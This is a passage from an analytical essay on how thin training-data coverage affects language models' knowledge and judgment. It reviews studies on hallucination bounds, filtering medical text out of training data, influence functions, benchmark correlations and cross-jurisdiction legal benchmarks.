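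Another possible explanation for the gap between the fields is the kind of disagreement among sources. Models gave complete answers to 38.9% of questions where the sources had measured or estimated something differently, compared with 18.0% where the sources only reported different things. Mother Teresa's two dates have a memorable explanation that biographers repeat, and 18 of the 32 models gave both. Reports put the price of the Freedom 251, a very cheap smartphone, at either $4 or $7, and no model gave both. If plain reporting discrepancies are more common among products than among famous people, the gap would exist even with equal amounts of text. The gap therefore does not isolate the effect of coverage.

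### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that a model will get some facts wrong even if its training data contains no errors. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, though it can work out how to spell an unfamiliar word from other words.

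Suppose a corpus states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. This rate estimates the chance that the next item drawn from the same source will be one that has not appeared before, a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. So if users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them, roughly 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday is not in the corpus.

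If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model has 365 possible dates (ignoring leap years) and no reason to prefer any of them. A model that imitates its training text will usually name one anyway, because the text normally states a date and seldom says "I don't know". That date will almost always be wrong. These errors come from facts that never appeared in training, and the number of such facts can be estimated from the number that appeared once.

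With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For the birthdays, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ. If δ is zero, the model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the formula no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues' simpler version, in which a 20% singleton rate means errors on at least 20% of birthday facts, is a good approximation when there is a lot of data.

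The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data has no errors and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors where the data contains mistakes or states facts in several ways.

The most important condition is calibration, which has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier example of models A and B. It concerns only the group of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. δ is the difference between how often the model produces answers from this group and how often they occur in the text it is imitating. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with any remaining gap could still improve its predictions.

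Post-training can break this link, so the formula is not a limit on every possible system. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for any stranger's birthday makes no such errors, although its output no longer matches its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

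Models can also get facts wrong that appear more than once in their training data. BLOOM missed three-quarters of the trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents. The formula gives a minimum error rate, and actual models can do considerably worse.

Professional work involves many facts that are close to arbitrary, such as the rate of a town's levy on second homes or the docket number of a ruling. The outcome of a hardship case is less arbitrary because courts tend to treat similar cases in similar ways, so a model could learn something useful about one tenant's case from other tenants' cases. The argument therefore applies to many of the facts that go into a judgment, but not to the judgment itself.

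### Removing medicine from the training data

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared models trained on the full text with models trained on text with the medical content filtered out.

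Their definition of medicine included symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, physiology and disease, and left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A small classifier judged each token in context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The filtering then took one of three forms:

- Loss masking let the model read the medical tokens but not learn to predict them.
- Token removal also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.
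- Document filtering deleted every page that a separate classifier labeled as medical.

The classifiers labeled only 18% of the pages as medical documents, but they found at least one medical token in about 77%. Much of the medical text in a web corpus evidently appears on pages about other things, so counting the pages on a topic can miss a lot of relevant text.

The main measure was loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical research articles and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model with token removal, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered one. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

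This is what the paper means by a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. The filtered model doesn't run more slowly, and training it 7,000 times longer on the same filtered text wouldn't necessarily repair it. The exact figure is uncertain. Because the researchers increased data in proportion to model size, 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute corresponds to a model with roughly 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main comparison, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured points.

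Filtering changes loss most directly, so Rathi and Radford also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on ordinary questions. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The scores in other subjects serve as a control, which the earlier retraining experiment lacked, and show that a general decline can't explain the results in medicine.

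The models also answered health questions that people often type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Models with token filtering answered correctly between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

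This experiment compares plenty of medical text with almost none, but real domains rarely differ that much. In the web corpus described earlier, health had only a few times as much text as crime and law. Two further tests suggest what happens in between. In the first, the researchers randomly switched some of the classifier's labels, so that some medical text stayed in and some other text came out. Even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective, and each further increase mattered less. In the second, they began filtering only after 40% of training, which made it about ten times less effective. Like the trivia results, both tests suggest that a model learns much more from the first portion of text on a subject than from later portions of the same size.

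The models with filtered data could still distinguish medical questions from others. After a short round of training to decline health questions, the model with token removal declined new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining more ordinary requests. However, models with token filtering were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model may recognise a whole missing field more easily than a gap within a field that its training data partly covers.

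None of the tests isolates judgment. Predicting research articles doesn't require any, and the entrance exams and search-engine questions mostly call for knowledge. The questions from the US licensing exam come closest, because they are written in the style of clinical cases, but each has a single correct answer among the options. A model that doesn't know what botulism is will fail a question about it however well it weighs evidence. To separate knowledge from judgment, researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same medical facts with each case and see whether the filtered models still made worse decisions.

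## What carries over from well-covered domains

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models trained without medical text lost most of their medical ability but did about as well as before in most other subjects. Similarly, a model asked about a thinly covered domain lacks much of the knowledge specific to that field but still has what it learned elsewhere. How well it can judge a question there depends on how much the question requires general skills, which any field with plenty of text could teach, and how much it requires knowledge specific to the field.

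### Skill and content in one hardship case

Suppose a landlord takes his eighty-four-year-old tenant to court and asks a model how likely he is to win. The tenant has a letter from her family doctor, written two days after she received notice to leave, warning that a move would make her dementia worse.

Part of the work is the same in any field. The model should give the doctor's letter less weight than a hospital report from before the dispute, because the doctor knew what the letter was for. It should start from how often tenants in similar cases win (the base rate) and adjust for the details. It should also notice anything exceptional, such as the daughter needing the flat for only one year. A model could learn to do these things from insurance claims, medical diagnoses or detective novels.

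The rest is local, including the rule on hardship, what a typical hardship case looks like, and how serious the courts consider each kind of mistake. The tenant may never recover from a wrongful eviction, whereas wrongly letting her stay means a longer commute for the daughter.

The skills need this content to work on, as the base rate shows. Bayes' rule says how to update it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

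Suppose letters like this one are three times as common in cases that tenants win as in cases they lose, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If tenants win half of these disputes, the letter raises her odds of winning from 1 to 3, which is a 75% chance. If they win only a fifth, it raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a 43% chance. Two models could both do this arithmetic correctly and still disagree about who will probably win, because one of them took its base rate from another country. Noticing exceptions also depends on knowledge of the domain, because a model can't tell that a fact is unusual without knowing what is usual.

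*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested how models weigh evidence in a game that required almost no domain knowledge. Models sampled a set of buttons to work out which one was biased, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With extended reasoning, all eight model configurations made good use of additional evidence, and their success rate rose by 40 percentage points on average. Without any step-by-step reasoning, only one configuration showed a clear rise. So models have some skill at weighing evidence that doesn't depend on a domain. But unlike a hardship case, the game supplied everything they needed to know.

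### Tracing answers back to documents

If models learn general methods, documents that demonstrate a method should help with many different questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for such documents. The researchers sampled 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each document had contributed to each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems.

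Deleting one document at a time and retraining would give the exact answer, but nobody could afford that. The researchers used influence functions, which approximate it:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how training on document x pushes the model's parameters, and ∇f describes how the answer's log probability responds to changes in those parameters. H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them. The minus sign is there because training reduces the loss L. A score of 1 means that the document raised the answer's log probability by about 1. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

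For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain many of the missing answers, and for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found intermediate results in documents that had little influence. Text showing how to solve such problems did have influence. When the task was to calculate the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for doing so for 16 of 20 problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

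Ruis and colleagues found that a document that helped a model with one slope problem also tended to help with others that had different numbers. This suggests that in thinly covered domains, a model needs examples of the method rather than of every case. A ruling on a tenant with heart disease might teach it something about a tenant with dementia. However, the study mostly found no such correlation between different types of problem, such as slopes and arithmetic. Code was unusually influential for every type, which hints at some broader transfer, but the study gives little reason to expect hardship rulings in immigration law to help with hardship in tenancy law.

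The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so the most influential documents for the mathematics problems may have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant, and partly because similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation. The choice of mathematics is a bigger limitation here, because the tenant's case, unlike a slope problem, can't be solved with a formula.

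### Scores that rise together

Another argument for transfer comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 between two in different categories.

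Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis to look for hidden quantities that could account for the shared variation, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of it. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate group. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in its score on a work-related one, although those eleven included the other three work-related ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure of 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, but it uses the same leaderboard, so it is not independent confirmation.

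Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost everything, whatever the reason. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop includes zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adjusted for model size instead, and Zhu reports that this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A few pairs of tests may be nearly unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a difficult test of general knowledge, but its minimum sample was only five models per pair.

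A high correlation between benchmark scores has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability improves everything. In the contingent one, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern. Anthropic's Claude models were better at multi-step computer tasks than their general level predicted, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

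If the contingent explanation is right, an obscure field that no developer has worked on benefits little from progress elsewhere, and it probably has no benchmark that would show this.

Correlations also describe how models rank, not how much worse they do in one field than in another. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in American contract law and 20, 30 and 40 in the bylaws of a small town. The correlation is perfect, yet every model scores 40 points lower on the bylaws. Someone could use the correlation to choose between the models, but not to decide whether to trust the chosen model.

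### Training in one domain and testing in another

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on whether training in one domain improves performance in another. The researchers took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output without running it) and tabular reasoning (questions about tables of data). They used reinforcement learning to train the base versions of two Qwen2.5 models on each domain separately, then tested each resulting model on 13 tasks spanning all six.

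Performance on mathematics, code and science improved when the training problems came from other domains, while performance on logic, simulation and tabular reasoning improved mainly when the model trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science so heavily that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out what the models had already learned. If so, a model has learned less about a thinly covered domain to begin with, and also improves less in that domain when it trains on others.

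But this explanation is a hypothesis, because the experiment varied the training problems and not the pretraining text. Difficulty could also explain the results. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on the easier tests much more than on the harder ones. Scores rose almost not at all on the tasks where they started lowest, which included some of the logic and simulation tasks. Both explanations could be partly right, since thin coverage may be one reason a task is difficult for a model. To separate them, researchers could take a model with public training data and compare tasks that have the same starting accuracy but different amounts of related text in that data.

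Training on one domain can hurt performance in another. Training on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised one mathematics score by 6.3 points but lowered a coding score by 9.2. But training on all six domains together worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a larger-scale version on all six domains and compared it with three models that other groups had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base, mostly on mathematics and science. On a logic puzzle, their model scored 39.4 and the others 1.0 or less. The others may have failed partly by giving answers in the wrong format, because scores near zero are surprising on a test that awards partial credit. Every task in the study had an answer that a program or another model could check, so the results are only indirect evidence about judgment.

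### Rare versions of simple tasks

An older line of research keeps difficulty nearly constant by using two versions of the same task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that models trained to predict the next word would do better on common tasks and with common answers, even where a fixed procedure gives the answer and commonness shouldn't matter. In one test, models had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for shifts of 12 and 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text.

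GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. When the shift was 12 places, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also decoded more messages correctly when the result was a likely sequence of words (51%) than when it was an unlikely one (13%). It correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare form.

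A year later, the same researchers tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare versions almost disappeared on the original tests but returned on harder ones. For example, when all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. The likelihood of the answer still made a large difference, with decoding accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

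Newer tests are less direct. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had six models count letters, and accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with extensive reasoning, but the test did not compare common and rare answers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts describing a general strategy helped most with the less common letter shifts, although GPT-4o did worse with these prompts. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to identify the original language of enciphered text, and it consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. This task is much harder than undoing a known shift, but the errors again lean towards what is common in training text.

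In a judgment task, leaning towards the usual answer is often sensible because it uses the base rate. It leads to errors when the usual answer is correct only for other places, as could happen with the question about a town's levy on second homes.

### Facts that a model recalls but doesn't use

Perhaps a developer could add the missing local content and rely on the model's general skills to apply it. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tried this with 283 cancer research findings from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Each finding compared two treatments for a particular condition. They used 12 methods to add the findings to five models with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters, then asked the models about each finding in several ways.

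Continued training worked best overall. The table shows the average change in accuracy for this group of methods.

| Type of question | Change after continued training |
|---|---|
| The comparison as originally worded | +49 points |
| The same comparison in other words | +36 points |
| The comparison with the treatments in reverse order | +19 points |
| An open question that requires reasoning with the finding | close to zero |
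| An open request for a treatment recommendation | close to zero |

None of the other methods meaningfully improved the open answers. When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, the models improved by 20 to 50 points on every type of question. The models had enough general skill to use the findings and could repeat those they had learned, but they didn't apply what they had learned when they weren't asked about it directly.

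Treatment recommendations are much closer to judgment than trivia questions, so this result matters for thinly covered domains. A model might state the hardship rule correctly when asked and still fail to apply it when advising the landlord. However, a short round of later training differs from pretraining on thousands of documents that contain a rule, and larger models may do better. GPT-4o graded the open answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two clinicians (rank correlations of 0.83 for the reasoning questions and 0.64 for recommendations).

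### Knowledge that experts don't write down

The local content discussed so far could all be written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people also have tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words. An experienced judge may sense that a doctor's letter is a favour to a patient without being able to list the signs. If the decisive part of expertise is tacit, a model could read everything published in a field and still lack that part.

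Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* makes this argument using 102 randomized trials of labour-market programmes, such as job training and wage subsidies. The same kind of programme could succeed in one place and fail in another. For vocational training, recorded features such as length, mentoring and the state of the economy explained only about 30% of the variation in results. The article suggests that the skill and experience of the people involved explain much of the rest. But the remaining 70% also includes measurement error and any unrecorded features, as Brookings acknowledges, so it is not a measure of tacit knowledge.

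Experts may be unable to state a pattern that is nevertheless visible in their decisions. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, points to the expert systems of the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the answers into if-then rules, but the systems never worked well outside narrow areas. Language models don't need anyone to state the rules, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the models' predictions fit the examples. Quan Cheng concludes that the most valuable abilities of models are the ones that no set of readable rules could capture. That is too strong, since the failure of rules people wrote in the 1980s doesn't prove that all possible rules would fail. The paper also reports no experiment. But it is convincing on the narrower point that a collection of cases can contain knowledge missing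 from every textbook.

A model needs enough cases to find a pattern that no one has written down. Suppose tenants with only a family doctor's letter lose 70% of the time and tenants with an independent report lose 40%, although no judge has ever written that the difference matters. With 1,000 rulings of each kind, there are 700 losses against 400, and a model could hardly miss the pattern. With ten of each, there are seven losses against four, which could easily be chance. The argument that models can learn unwritten patterns from decisions is therefore weakest for domains with few recorded decisions, where such learning would be most useful.

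Learning from case records also fails if the records leave out what the expert noticed. If judges respond to how confused a tenant seems at the hearing, but their rulings never describe it, a model won't learn to do the same from even a million rulings unless courts start recording those observations.

An experiment could show which problem is more serious in a given field. Some experienced judges would attend hearings, while others would decide the same cases from the written file alone. Researchers would also train models on growing numbers of past decisions, with the judges' reasons removed, and give them the same files. If the judges who had only the file agreed with those who attended much less than the attending judges agreed with each other, the file would lack important information that more training on such files couldn't supply. If they agreed nearly as much, researchers would check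 whether the models caught up with the file-only judges as the number of past decisions grew. If the models caught up, the result would support Quan Cheng's position. If they stopped improving well short of the judges, it would support the view that some expertise is hard to learn from records, even when the records contain everything the expert needs.

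## Isolating the effect of coverage in law and medicine

Suppose a model correctly answers 82% of questions about the law of one country and 61% about the law of another, and the first country has much more legal text online. The gap may not be due to coverage, the obvious explanation, because the two sets of questions almost certainly differ in other ways too, and some of those differences can produce a 21-point gap on their own.

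### Other explanations for a gap

The questions about the second country may be harder, or come in a harder format. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on three kinds of medical question. On multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, the models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1. On written cases that stated the clinical question, they scored between 0.292 and 0.658. On laboratory reports where they had to work out what was wrong, they scored between 0.182 and 0.447. These drops are far larger than many gaps between domains, and because all the questions were medical, the drops have little to do with how much medical text exists. Difficulty alone can't account for them either, because Zhao and colleagues note that the answer format, the scoring and the information supplied all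 changed together.

Question format can also change how models compare. In *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests on Taiwanese law, GPT-4o answered 66.2% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly and Qwen3-235B answered 69.1% correctly. On the essay questions, GPT-4o fully met 52 points in the marking schemes and Qwen fully met 115.

Most pairs of legal systems also differ in language. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues translated one year of the multiple-choice questions into English and Simplified Chinese and gave them to GPT-4o. Its average accuracy stayed about the same. In English, it did better on a law about officials' property declarations, which borrows heavily from American ethics law, and worse on laws with thresholds specific to Taiwan, such as the tax codes. The result might be different for a weaker model or a language with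 much less text than Chinese.

Scores may also be lower in one domain because its experts disagree more. Agreement can vary within a single test too. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, physicians graded answers, and each physician's grades were compared with a reference based on the other physicians' grades. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 on whether an answer had found the right evidence, but only from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it had applied the evidence correctly.

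Finally, the test questions may have leaked into the training data. This is more likely in a well-covered domain, where students and teachers discuss old exams online, and it inflates that domain's score. Chen and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing accuracy across exam years. A model that had memorised old exams should do worse on exams held after its training ended, but accuracy was flat from 2020 to 2024, even for models trained before the latest questions came out.

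### A matched comparison

A matched comparison changes the domain while keeping the task and its difficulty as constant as possible. To compare two legal systems, researchers could write, for each legal issue, one set of facts, such as a landlord who wants a flat for his daughter, and ask the same question under both laws. The questions would be new and unpublished, share one answer format, and appear in both languages. Lawyers from each country would answer first, with the statutes in front of them, and the researchers would keep only the issues on which the two groups were about equally accurate and agreed among themselves about equally often.

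The model would then answer every question twice, once closed-book and once with the relevant statutes in the prompt. Here are some invented results:

| | Closed-book | Statutes supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered jurisdiction | 82% | 86% | 4 points |
| Thinly covered jurisdiction | 61% | 80% | 19 points |
| Gap | 21 points | 6 points | |

Supplying the statutes removes 15 points of the 21-point gap between the jurisdictions. The model could evidently apply most of the thinly covered jurisdiction's rules once it had them, so its main problem was recalling them. Some of the narrowing could be a ceiling effect, because the model started at 82% in the other jurisdiction and had less room to improve there. But a ceiling effect probably isn't the whole explanation, because the statutes removed about half of the model's errors in the thinly covered jurisdiction (19 of 39 points)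 and less than a quarter in the other (4 of 18).

The result does not prove that thin coverage caused the poor recall. The second jurisdiction's law might contain more arbitrary numbers, or it might have changed recently. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier test on amendments to Chinese criminal law, in which models kept applying the old rules. To connect the gap to coverage, the researchers would have to either count the relevant text in an open corpus and repeat the comparison across many jurisdictions, or change the training data, as in the experiment that filtered out medical text.

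The remaining 6-point gap doesn't measure a difference in judgment either. It could come from court practice that the statutes don't mention, from leftover differences in difficulty, or from chance. It could also be too small, because finding the right section is part of a lawyer's job, and the researcher has already done that for the model. Giving the model the whole legal code would be more realistic, but the result would then also depend on how well the model searches.

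Chance is a serious problem with small tests. For two separate groups of questions, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 80% from 70% accuracy takes 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 cases per group. Detecting the closed-book gap of 21 points takes about 70 questions per jurisdiction, but detecting the remaining gap of 6 points takes about 610.

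These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about one statute provide less evidence than ten independent questions, because a model that hasn't learned the statute may miss them all.

### The same facts under three legal systems

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest existing test to this design. It gives models the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian ratifying it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

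The test has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. It uses three tasks:

- In the single-jurisdiction task, the model picks the right conclusion under one named legal system.
- In the joint task, it picks the option that gives the right conclusions for all three systems.
- In the matching task, it gets a pool of conclusions and has to assign one to each system.

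Yang and colleagues tested 17 models. The table gives accuracy by jurisdiction for six of them, in per cent.

| Model | China, single | California, single | Germany, single | China, matching | California, matching | Germany, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
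| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 |

On the single-jurisdiction task, the strongest models were nearly perfect in every jurisdiction. All ten medium-sized and small models did worst on German law, sometimes by a wide margin. Chinese developers released all ten, so these models may well have trained on much more Chinese than German law. But Yang and colleagues didn't count training text, so CrossLex doesn't measure coverage. The German rules might also be harder, or their wrong answers more tempting.

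The results of the matching task make a simple coverage explanation less convincing. Qwen3.7-Max did worst on German law in the single-jurisdiction task, but in the matching task it did best on German law and worst on Chinese law. If the ranking of jurisdictions depends on the task format, a gap measured in one format doesn't directly measure how much the model knows about each country's law. The matching task also shows that models can know the legal conclusions but mix up which jurisdiction they belong to. GPT-5.6 got 98.1% on the joint task but assigned all three conclusions correctly in only 43.7% of matching questions.

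The near-perfect scores are partly a result of how the researchers built the test. A language model wrote the questions, and a question stayed in only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer with suitable citations. Legal professionals then reviewed what was left. This process probably removed many questions about rules that even leading models don't know, and those are the questions where thin coverage would show up. (Oddly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still got only 72.7% on German law, although its predecessor had helped to select the questions. That looks more like a problem with the prompt or the format than missing knowledge.)

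The test is also small when split by task and country. Most of the published percentages are consistent with 77 single-jurisdiction questions per country, so the gap between 100% and 93.5% for Qwen3.7-Max is a difference of five questions. The 33-point gap between California and Germany for Qwen3-8B, however, is much too large to be chance.

Models were also better at choosing the right conclusion than at justifying it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every single-jurisdiction question right, but its citations scored only 46.1 out of 100 for matching the correct legal sources. When Yang and colleagues supplied legal texts through a search system, models chose better answers in some settings, but the combined score for answers and citations improved little.

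### Models trained on local text

Another way to look for a coverage effect is to compare models that have seen different amounts of text from the same jurisdiction. Of the 13 models Chen and colleagues tested, three had extra training on Traditional Chinese and Taiwanese material. They conclude that such models consistently beat larger general-purpose ones on open-ended tasks and on predicting court judgments. The June 2026 results support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests.

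Two language models graded the essays against official marking schemes containing 580 points. Llama-Taiwan-70B fully met 55 points, about as many as the 53 met by the larger gpt-oss-120b. The small Taiwanese model Breeze-7B fully met 10, compared with 17 for gpt-oss-20b, though it left out fewer points. The best general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fully met 166 and 160.

Llama-Taiwan-70B and Llama-3.1-405B are a better comparison because they come from the same family. The Taiwanese model is about a sixth of the size, but it fully met 55 points, compared with 21 for the larger model, and answered 63.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 60.5%. This is decent evidence that local training helps, though it would be stronger if the study had also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model without the Taiwanese training.

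In the court judgment task, each model predicted the sentence and the applicable statutes from the facts of 535 criminal cases. Llama-Taiwan-8B came within three months of the actual prison term in 56.8% of cases, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (50.3%), GPT-5 (40.4%) and gpt-oss-120b (4.3%). It also cited the right statutes most often, although only 9.9% of the time. But it did worst on the essays, where it fully met five points. Chen and colleagues infer that its training data contained many court rulings and that it was reciting sentences from memory. The test cases are public and date from 2013 to 2024, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

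Memorising particular rulings and learning what courts usually do would both raise the score, but only the second would help with a new case. For example, a model that has seen thousands of theft cases could learn the usual sentence for theft, which is the benefit coverage should provide. Testing the models on rulings issued after their training ended would separate the two effects.

All 13 models missed the same 290 of the 16,493 multiple-choice exam questions. These questions involved 149 statutes, mostly obscure ones such as the law that sets up the National Palace Museum. The easier questions cover the same legal system in the same language and format, so thin training-data coverage is a plausible reason for the misses, but some of the 290 questions are hard in other ways.

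In one of them, a widowed parent with two sons gives the first NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the second NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. The models had to work out how much the first son inherits. Under the relevant article of the civil code, the gift for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the gift for studying does not. The estate is therefore worth NT$4.5 million, and each son's share is NT$2.25 million. The first son gets all of his share in cash, and the second gets NT$0.75 million because he has already had the rest. Eleven of the 13 models answered NT$1.5 million, which is the result of treating the two gifts alike.

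Chen and colleagues attribute errors on questions like this to the calculation required. The arithmetic is easy, though, so the models may instead have failed to recall the rule or recognize that it applied. Giving them the article would help show which. If they then answered correctly, the problem was probably recall.

### Supplying the law for a written ruling

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the law and tested them on the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam, which requires judgment, has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written ruling on an invented case.

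The researchers first practised on 249 questions from earlier exams. They tried the models closed-book, with a simple search of the statutes, and with a more elaborate system that also searched rulings and legal commentary. GPT-4.1 did best, with these scores:

| What GPT-4.1 received | Earlier exams | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| Statutes found from the question | 80.7% | 78.0% |
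| Statutes found from the question and the answer options | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Material from the elaborate system | 88.4% | 74.0% |

The elaborate system added 10.5 points on the earlier exams and only 2 on the new one. Leakage may explain the higher scores on old questions, but it would have helped the closed-book model too. The examiners also told the researchers that the exams differed in difficulty. Karp and colleagues had developed their system on the old exams, which would tend to raise its scores on them. With only 50 new questions, the difference between 74% and 84% is five answers.

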